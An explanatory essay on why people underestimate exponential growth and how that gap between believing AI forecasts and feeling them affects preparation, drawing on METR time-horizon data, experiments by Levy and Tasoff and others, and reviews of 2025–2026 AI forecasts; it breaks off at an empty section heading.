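# Believing and feeling forecasts of exponential AI progress, and what the gap does to preparation

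## From a forecast to preparation: the steps and the terms

A person can agree that the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) doubles every few months and still make twenty-year plans that leave AI out. For example, a programmer might sincerely say that AI will probably transform most office work within a decade, yet keep a twenty-year mortgage based on her present salary and leave her retirement plans unchanged. Companies and governments can likewise forecast rapid change in one document and ignore it in their staffing plans.

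Such cases lack preparation, which means committing money, time or effort before a change arrives, for example by saving, retraining, building capacity or passing rules. Several steps lie between hearing a forecast and preparing for it, and the programmer may have stopped at any of them. Poor arithmetic, which often gets the blame, is only one possible cause.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

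A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per period. Each doubling then takes the same time, the doubling time. If the quantity starts at h₀ and doubles every T months, its value after t months is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T).

Exponential growth can be slow, although people often mistakenly use "exponential" to mean "fast". Savings that earn 2% a year grow exponentially and take 35 years to double.

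Suppose that the best AI system today can handle tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length, the system's time horizon, doubles every seven months. In 28 months it will double four times, to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours. Someone else sees that the horizon rose from half an hour to an hour over the past seven months and expects the same half-hour gain in each of the next four periods, which gives 3 hours. Both forecasts start from the same two data points, and at first it is hard to tell which is right because they are only half an hour apart after seven months, at 2 hours and 1.5 hours. After 56 months, they are 256 hours and 5 hours.

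The horizon in this example grows by about 10% a month. The same percentage adds six minutes in the first month and an hour and a half in the twenty-eighth. Over a year the horizon multiplies by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the same conversion in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* and get annual growth of over 200%, which comes to more than a thousandfold in six years. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, which is in the exponent. Shortening it from seven months to 3.6 raises the yearly factor from 3.3 to about 10.

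Psychologists and economists call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by neglecting compounding exponential growth bias, and they have measured it in many experiments.

### A short history of the idea

The warning is much older than the experiments. In a legend that Arabic writers were telling by the thirteenth century, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, and double the previous number on each square after that. The king thinks this modest. The 64 squares come to 2⁶⁴ − 1 grains, more than 18 quintillion, and the last square needs one grain more than all the earlier squares combined. The physicist Albert Bartlett lectured for decades on how the same arithmetic applies to population and energy use. O'Neill and colleagues quote his view that humanity has no greater shortcoming than "our inability to understand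 the exponential function". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a similar complaint about forecasts of technology. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* contrasted an "intuitive linear" view, in which change continues at today's pace, with a "historical exponential" one. He thought that most long-range forecasters held the linear view without noticing.

The phrase "feel the AGI" is more recent. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any intellectual task a human can. The phrase spread from the AI company OpenAI around 2022, where Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, used it as a slogan. Its meaning isn't settled. Some people use it to mean remembering without a reminder, whenever a plan depends on it, that AGI is probably coming. Others mean an emotional reaction. Sceptics apply it to people who have adopted their friends' forecast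 that AGI will arrive soon without working one out themselves. In the first two senses, at least, someone can get the calculation right and still not feel the AGI, which is a different failing from the miscalculation that bothered Bartlett and Kurzweil.

### Time horizon, and the trend in it

The best-known exponential curve in AI is a chart of time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many people first encounter the case for taking AI seriously through METR's work, according to Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer cited in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because scores on ordinary AI tests are a poor guide to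 practical use.

The measurement starts with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. An AI agent (a model with tools, working through many steps) then tries every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success p for a task of length t:

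p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since p equals one half when t equals h. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter but has risen along a very similar trend.

The measure is easy to misread. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. That person is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than an employee who already knows the code. The even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, not the chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand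 one-hour mathematics problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

The first two values in the table come from Kwa and colleagues, and the third comes from METR's page. Cotra (2026) reports the two values for Anthropic's Claude Opus models in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last value comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays an account of METR's November 2026 update from the news outlet The Information.

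| Model | When measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | model of 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is a little over four doublings in about fifteen months, whereas the worked example allowed twenty-eight months for four doublings.

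Published doubling times have shortened accordingly. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of 228 tasks and found 196 days for the whole period and 131 days for models from 2023 onwards. Faisal relays a figure of 3.6 months for November.

The individual values are less certain than they look in the table. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the set contained few tasks long enough to test the model properly, and in May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, partly addressed this problem. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue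 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks as well as open-ended ones, and the models did far worse on the open-ended ones. For instance, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

A trend forecast is a prediction made by extending a measured past trend. Cotra, who works at METR, made one in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that pace, the longest horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that the pace had picked up and forecast 24 hours, which already looked too low by March.

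The time horizon is what doubles, so the shorthand "AI capability doubles every few months" can mislead. O'Neill and colleagues go from a seven-month doubling to the statement that AI systems become over three times "more capable" each year, but there is no unit of capability in which to check that. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every available measure tracks something related to capability, but none gives a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows the problem in METR's own data, where going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These objections don't undermine the trend in time horizons itself, but how far it carries over to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts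 in AI are Wrong*, points to much shorter horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

### Five steps that can fail separately

To get from a trend forecast to preparation, a person has to read the curve, trust it, accept its implications, feel it as real, and act. Separating these steps matters because a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. A clearer chart might help someone who answers "3 hours" in the worked example, but it won't help someone who answers "16 hours" and then forgets about it. Even if four in five people managed each step, and managing one had no bearing on the next, only about a third would get through all five.

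Reading the curve is the easiest step to test because it requires no opinion about AI. A tester gives the programmer the starting value and the doubling time, tells her to assume that the growth continues, and asks what the horizon will be in 28 months. If her answer is near 3, she has misread the curve.

Suppose she answers 16, but says 6 when someone asks what she actually expects. She has read the curve but does not trust it. The difference between the number she calculates and the number she would bet on shows her distrust, but it doesn't prove she is wrong, because growth can stop and the measurements may be off. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3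 in either direction. Her distrust counts as a failure only if, over many forecasts, she consistently discounts the trend by more than the results justify.

Accepting the implications means letting the forecast change one's other predictions. The programmer might say that AI will probably complete month-long software projects within two years, and a few questions later expect her employer to hire as many junior programmers as it does now. METR itself warns that a long horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. If she has an obstacle of this kind in mind, her two answers are consistent. She has failed to accept the implications if she can name no obstacle, or if she finds a new one each time the last one no longer applies. One possible cause is motivated reasoning, which means judging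 evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one would like to be true.

A person's stated belief is what she says is probable when asked. Her gut-level belief is the expectation that shows in her feelings, her attention and her unprompted plans. To see whether the forecast feels real to her, an interviewer has to avoid mentioning it at first, and can ask her to describe her working life in twenty years before asking about AI. If she leaves AI out of the description but then gives it a high probability of transforming her profession, her two beliefs differ. Surprise is another sign. If she has called an event likely and is badly shaken when it happens, she is probably engaged in predictable updating, which means changing her belief after an event in a way she could have foreseen and so should have allowed for earlier. Psychologists would look here at psychological distance, which is how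 far off an event seems in time, place, likelihood or relevance to oneself.

People do not always take the steps in this order. A pension trustee may move money because a rule requires it, and feel nothing. Someone else may lose sleep over AGI because their coworkers do, without having looked at any charts.

A failure to act shows up in bank statements and calendars or, for a government, in budgets and laws. The programmer now thinks about AI every day and has changed nothing. Whether that is a failure depends on what she could have done. If she expects upheaval but cannot tell which skills will keep their value, an expensive retraining course may be a worse choice than waiting. An organisation can fail to act even if none of its members has failed. Every minister in a cabinet may be convinced and alarmed by the forecast, and the cabinet may still pass nothing, because each of them would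 suffer politically for proposing a measure whose benefits arrive after the next election.

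## How people underestimate exponential growth

People who know a quantity's starting value and doubling time but still underestimate its growth usually work out the increase in the first period and add the same amount for each later one. This leaves out compounding, the growth on earlier growth. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) expresses the error in a formula with a single number, α (alpha), for how much of the compounding a person takes into account.

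### A model of the error

Suppose a sum P grows at a rate i for n periods. Its true final value is P(1 + i)^n. A person with accuracy α perceives

V = P × [(1 + αi)^n + (1 − α) × i × n].

The first term compounds, but at the reduced rate αi. The second term adds the remaining interest in equal instalments that earn no interest themselves. She sees the true curve if α is 1, because the second term is then zero, and a straight line if α is 0, because the first term then stays at 1.

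The earlier example of a one-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months fits the formula. The horizon grows by 100% in each seven-month period, so i is 1, and 28 months make four periods.

| α | Calculation for 28 months | Perceived horizon after 28 months | After 56 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 4 | 5 hours | 9 hours |
| 0.5 | 1.5⁴ + 0.5 × 4 | about 7 hours | about 30 hours |
| 1 | 2⁴ | 16 hours | 256 hours |

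In that example, the linear forecaster answers 3 hours because he saw only a past gain of half an hour and repeated it. The fully biased forecaster answers 5 hours because he knows that the horizon doubles, so he expects the next gain to be a full hour and repeats that instead.

In this model, a person with α = 0.5 is halfway to accuracy, but her forecast of 7 hours is much closer to the linear forecast of 5 than to the correct 16. Her forecast for 56 months is too low by a factor of more than eight. Even slight neglect of compounding produces a large error over enough periods. Levy and Tasoff calculate that someone with an α of 0.9 would underestimate the yearly cost of a loan at 1% a day by 30%.

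The size of the error also depends on the period used to state the growth rate. The same horizon grows by about 10% a month, and a fully biased person given that monthly rate will expect just under 4 hours after 28 months, instead of 5. The growth is the same, but the person now neglects compounding across 28 monthly periods rather than four seven-month periods.

### How common the bias is, and what it costs

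Levy and Tasoff measured α in a sample recruited to represent the US population. Of 990 people invited, 569 finished. One of the ten questions asked what fixed sum would match $100 after it had grown at 10% a period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, and a person who ignores compounding would say $300. Participants earned 80 cents for an answer within 10% of the correct one, and less for a near miss. They had a week, worked wherever they liked, and could use a calculator or ask a friend.

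A third of respondents had an α of zero. The median was 0.53, which implies an answer of about $375 to the $100 question, and only 4% were fully accurate. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a median of 0.96, though people who use a calculator may differ from the rest in other ways.

These payments were small, and people might try harder with their own money. The bias also causes only small errors when growth is slow. At 5% a period for 20 periods, even a fully biased person's estimate is only 25% too low. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found larger errors at faster growth rates when they asked about a spreading disease. At 9% growth a day, 65% of participants showed the bias, and the median answer was 5,000 cases when the true number was 12,923. At 26% a day, 90% showed the bias, and the median answer was 15,000 when the true number was 999,253.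 Fewer participants made the error when given doubling times instead of growth rates. Time horizons that double every few months, projected several years ahead, are more like the faster-growing disease.

People who neglect compounding should expect too little from their savings and worry too little about their debts. Levy and Tasoff had financial records for 296 of their participants. Those with an α of 1 had 55% to 90% more in assets than those with an α of 0, after adjusting for income, age, education, household size and other factors. The range reflects two ways of weighting the sample. Levy and Tasoff do not claim that the bias caused this difference, since having large savings could also reduce the bias by giving people more chances to watch interest compound.

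In work that Levy and Tasoff summarise, the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman had reported a similar link in 2009. They used data on American households from the 1977 and 1983 Survey of Consumer Finances. When asked about a one-year loan with monthly repayments, 98% of respondents underestimated the interest rate that the repayments implied. Those with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, held less of their wealth in shares, saved less and had lower net worth. They did not have more long-term debt, which Stango and Zinman's model also predicted.

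The loan question is an imperfect test of exponential growth bias. If a shop lends $1,000 and takes back $1,200 in twelve equal monthly payments, most people would think the interest rate is 20%. The annual rate is about 35%, mainly because the customer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Someone can miss this and still understand compounding well. Levy and Tasoff also object that Stango and Zinman asked only one question, that nobody was paid for accuracy, and that answers depended on what people believed about typical rates. Using ten questions that avoid most of these problems, they still found the link with wealth.

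People who are bad at calculating exponential growth may not seek help because they overestimate their own ability. Levy and Tasoff tested this in a laboratory experiment, described in an early version of the paper (2012) and later published separately as *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (2017). Students answered 32 questions about growing assets without a calculator. One question, drawn at random, would pay up to $25 for an accurate answer. Before answering, each student bid the most they would pay for the correct answer, under rules that made it best to bid honestly. Among the 49 students who received no help, errors cost an average of $13.94 a question, but the average bid was only $5.76. Those whose answers were furthest off were also the most overconfident. Giving some students a spreadsheet didn't improve their answers.

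In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) also found that people overrate their intuitive estimates. Their participants, however, were willing to pay more for a calculator than it was worth to them, often far more. So people do not always refuse help, but in both experiments they misjudged how much they needed.

### The 1975 experiment and its rivals

The first published experiment on the bias, as far as Levy and Tasoff know, came from the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria in 1975. They showed people the beginning of a rising series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) cite the most striking result, that 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct answer and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

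Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple rule described these answers. People multiplied by a constant factor at each step, which is the right method, but their factor was much too small. If the true factor was c, they behaved roughly as if it were c^β, with β typically below 0.2. For a series that doubles, a β of 0.2 means growth of 15% a step. Someone who has seen 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 would then expect about 28 after four more steps, when the correct answer is 256. Seeing more of the series does not correct the error, according to a follow-up study, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*.

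People's low estimates of exponential growth don't come from a general inability to extrapolate trends. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) showed 521 people both linear and exponential trends and asked them to continue each one, either by naming a number or by pointing to a place on the graph. The participants' linear extrapolations were precise and largely unbiased.

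Reluctance to write down enormous numbers might also make people's answers too low, but it would not explain why some answers are too high. Levy and Tasoff included questions on which neglecting compounding should make answers too high, and the average answer to those was too high. For example, a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves an investor 1% poorer, but someone who neglects compounding would expect to break even. On one such question, where the gains and losses left the asset's value unchanged, 58% of participants thought it would grow and 22% thought it would shrink.

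A third possibility is that the participants read the curve correctly but doubted that it would continue. In that case Wagenaar and Sagaria would have measured distrust of the trend, which comes at the next step towards preparation and is much easier to defend than misreading the curve. Levy and Tasoff ruled out such doubts by stipulating the growth rate for every period. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast avoided the problem by asking people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, which required no forecasting. The average estimates rose in an almost straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

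The huge errors of 1975 are a poor guide to the general size of the bias, since the median American in Levy and Tasoff's sample did much better with a stated rate and a week to think. But people have consistently underestimated exponential growth in studies using money, disease and abstract graphs, whether or not they were paid.

### Why people make the error

The simplest explanation is that people assume a constant increase in each interval, which works well for linear trends. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) describes this mistake in how people judged COVID-19 infections. People seem to have used the same method in Levy and Tasoff's study, where a third of all answers to the plain growth questions were exactly the number that simple interest gives. Three-quarters of participants correctly said that $100 growing at 4% for one period becomes $104. They could have solved the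 longer problems by repeating that step, but most of them didn't. Only 19% correctly worked out how much more a saver must put in if she starts one period late, although that question also required only a one-period calculation.

Anchoring is the other main candidate explanation. People who anchor start from a number they have just seen, such as the latest value in a series, and adjust it too little. This fits the 1975 results better than linear extrapolation does, because participants' forecasts fell below even a straight line through the last two points. After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, repeating the last gain of 8 gives 48 in four steps, while a β of 0.2 gives 28.

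Shrinking quantities help separate the two explanations. An asset that loses 10% a year keeps 59% of its value after five years. Someone who ignores compounding subtracts 10 points five times and answers 50%, which is too low, while someone who anchors on the starting value answers too high, perhaps 70%. On Levy and Tasoff's questions about shrinking assets, twice as many people answered too low as too high, which favours the explanation that people ignore compounding.

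My reading of these results would be misleading if it forced one cause on both tasks.

People who are given a growth rate seem to apply it linearly, adding the same amount each period, while those who see only a series of values seem to make predictions too close to the last one. The same person could therefore make different errors about AI depending on whether she hears a doubling time or looks at a chart of past time horizons.

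In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors when the series was falling instead of rising. About a quarter of participants in the numerical conditions gave the statistically correct continuation. Anchoring may also explain this result, because a falling series can fall only as far as zero, so an estimate that stays close to the last value is less wrong.

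Older people in Levy and Tasoff's US sample were no more accurate than younger ones, despite more years of loans and savings accounts. Lack of experience may therefore not explain the error, even though few things in daily life double repeatedly for long. Levy and Tasoff also looked for learning in a laboratory game, in which students bought food for a simulated dog over several days and could borrow at 75% interest a day. Some students committed to a full plan at the start, while others chose day by day and saw their balance each time. When all the income arrived on the last day, 74% of the first group and 68% of the second went bankrupt, most of them by the end of the second day. The students who saw their balances cut back as the debt grew, but by then they had spent too much to recover. Neither group improved during the experiment.

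The pandemic exposed whole populations to exponential growth but apparently did little to improve their estimates of it. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) tested 122 people with charts of an epidemic when the subject was constantly in the news. They still underestimated the growth badly, especially at later stages of the epidemic.

The evidence on whether mathematical training helps is mixed. Education did not correlate with α in the US sample, and Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, note that the bias occurs even among people with advanced mathematical education. In the laboratory, Levy and Tasoff found no benefit from advanced mathematics courses among the 49 students who worked without help. In a larger group of 96, which included students with a spreadsheet, the typical answer from those who had taken such courses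 was around four-fifths of the correct value, compared with half for otherwise similar students.

Training probably helps only people who notice that a problem calls for it. Anyone who can double a number can get from 1 to 16, but an intuitive answer comes to mind first and seems good enough. Levy and Tasoff tested a remedy, and the result is consistent with this. For a second set of questions, they gave 185 participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant rate. Participants could almost read the answers to the simpler questions off the graph, yet they were no more accurate than the control group. Levy and Tasoff suspect that the people who would have used the graph were already using tools of their own.

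### When someone supplies the answer

Exponential growth bias is an error in estimating a curve, so it can explain inaction only where people have to do the estimating. Borrowers have to when lenders don't state the annual interest rate. In later work that Levy and Tasoff also summarise, Stango and Zinman studied a US law requiring lenders to state it. Where regulators enforced the law, the gap between the rates paid by the most and the least biased borrowers narrowed. With the rate in front of them, borrowers could compare loans without understanding compounding any better.

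Forecasts of AI progress often give the projected figure as well as the growth rate. A programmer who reads that time horizons will reach 16 hours in 28 months may still misjudge what they will be at later dates, but a forecast for those dates would correct that. If she has seen one and still hasn't changed her twenty-year plans, the reason isn't that she failed to account for compounding.

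## How forecasts of AI progress have fared, and how far to trust the trend

A person who correctly calculates a 16-hour time horizon may still bet on 6 hours because she doubts that the trend will last. Whether she is wise to lower her estimate depends partly on how similar doubts have turned out, and by late 2026 enough forecasts had resolved to check. People who expected AI systems to improve slowly have mostly been wrong, while those who expected slow economic change have done much better.

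### Eighteen months of forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared what had happened by October 2026 with forecasts from AI experts, the heads of AI companies, the general public, and superforecasters, who are people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events. He also scored himself. In August 2025 he had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and made formal forecasts there.

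| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
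| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most on the two tests, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors overall. Experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company heads were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who took their six-month promises to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

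Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. Second, he overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Todd follows AI for a living, yet his second error is similar to the one in the compound-interest experiments. His correction also has limits, since no score can double past 100%.

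### One forecast in full: a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down.

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked an easier question, which also counted solutions reached with substantial help from AI. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. Todd's estimate for a solution by December 2027 was 7%.

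In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Todd sets the forecasts against that result.

The survey's median date was 28 years too late. The panel's error is harder to judge, because a 60% chance by 2040 includes some chance of 2026. If the experts thought the event was equally likely in each of the fifteen years, provided it hadn't already happened, they gave each year about a 6% chance. If they expected AI to improve, they presumably gave the first year less. A single surprise of that size proves little about the panel, but luck is a less plausible explanation when most of the other misses are in the same direction.

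Todd's figure was low because he thought there might be a large gap between solving problems with known answers, as in tests such as FrontierMath, and having new insights. His suspicion was sensible, but the gap turned out to be small. By October, he notes, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

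### How the scoring could mislead

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts for the end of that year. Some forecasts could already have proved too low, but any that looked too high still had two months to come true. Early scoring is therefore more likely to catch forecasts that were too low than ones that were too high. For example, Todd says his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too optimistic, but it couldn't yet count as a miss.

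Some of the misses also share a cause. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rose partly because companies had learned to train models to reason. Someone who failed to foresee this would miss on all three, so the table has fewer independent tests than rows. Todd had also argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and another scorer might have picked other questions.

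Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey predictions for that year with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. So the errors Todd found were not inevitable. His FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, lower than the survey's median for a year earlier.

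Most forecasters, including Todd, also predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd judges that they were right. The forecasts that proved too low were mainly about AI's test scores and revenue.

### The case for an S-curve

Nothing grows exponentially for ever, and a forecaster who predicts a slowdown could be wrong for years before it arrives. The usual alternative to an exponential is an S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential, grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point, and then levels off at a ceiling.

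Early on, the two are nearly impossible to tell apart. If E(t) is an exponential curve and L is the ceiling, the matching S-curve is

S(t) = E(t) / (1 + E(t)/L).

While E is small compared with L, the denominator is close to 1 and the curves almost coincide. In the earlier example, the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. If the ceiling is 100 hours, the S-curve starts about half a minute below the exponential. After 28 months it gives 14 hours instead of 16, and after 56 months it gives 72 hours instead of 256. At the inflection point E equals L, so the S-curve is at half the exponential, or one doubling behind. By comparison, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans more than three doublings. METR gives a related reason for not fitting S-curves to its data, which is that with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the measurements produce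 very different estimates of the ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's values for the 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. It fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

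That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so GPT-2's two-second horizon has almost no effect on the fit and the last few models determine the curve's shape. METR minimises errors in the horizon's logarithm, which gives every doubling since 2019 equal weight. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data they had used to fit them. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and call continued exponential growth plausible.

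Later measurements contradict the S-curve fit. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the June 2025 inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to that value must have a ceiling below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling in February 2026, even at the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, and GPT-6 Astra was far above it by November. Measurement error is too small to explain the gap, which was roughly ninefold by November. A correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered recent horizons by only up to 20%.

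### What survives of the argument

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which has more to teach. They treat a system's horizon as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which learns from vast amounts of text. The other is reasoning, the training of a model to work through intermediate steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve:

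horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that they estimate from the data. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays near METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

The few months since July are too short a time to rule out a later plateau. But the horizon hasn't fallen below METR's old trend of doubling every seven months. In November it was around four times what that trend, starting from GPT-5, would have given.

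The model's reasoning doesn't depend on its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing at a roughly exponential pace until the last one levels off. A smooth trend can therefore consist of separate breakthroughs, each taking over as the previous one fades. Anyone who extends the trend is betting that breakthroughs will keep coming, whether or not she knows what the next one will be. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate falls each time an S-curve levels off, because fewer are still rising. But doubling times have shortened since 2023, so either new S-curves have arrived faster than old ones leveled off, or the model is wrong.

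Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran the test that Ge and colleagues lacked data for. It fitted rival curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues from one such measure that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, when they began training reasoning models on a large scale. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding agents that now help to build AI. That explanation would suggest further acceleration, whereas a one-off gain from reasoning models that reached Anthropic late would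 not.

### Faster progress in pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of 13 OpenAI base models trained since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures, excluding OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup between four and ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

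The first part of this record supports Ge and colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, barely differ in loss. OpenAI's base models had stalled, much as in the two-part model, and reasoning kept the trend going in the meantime. The model left out the possibility that base models might start improving again.

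It is unclear how long the new pace will last. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the obvious explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. That would produce a sharp bend in the trend, but not necessarily a lasting new rate. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

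Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that two broad indexes of capability show no matching acceleration. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they turn longer outputs into better answers, so test results could rise while loss hardly changes.

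The loss data are therefore a poor reason to multiply anyone's forecast by seven. But they do count against a popular argument for expecting a slowdown, that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

### From capability to social effect

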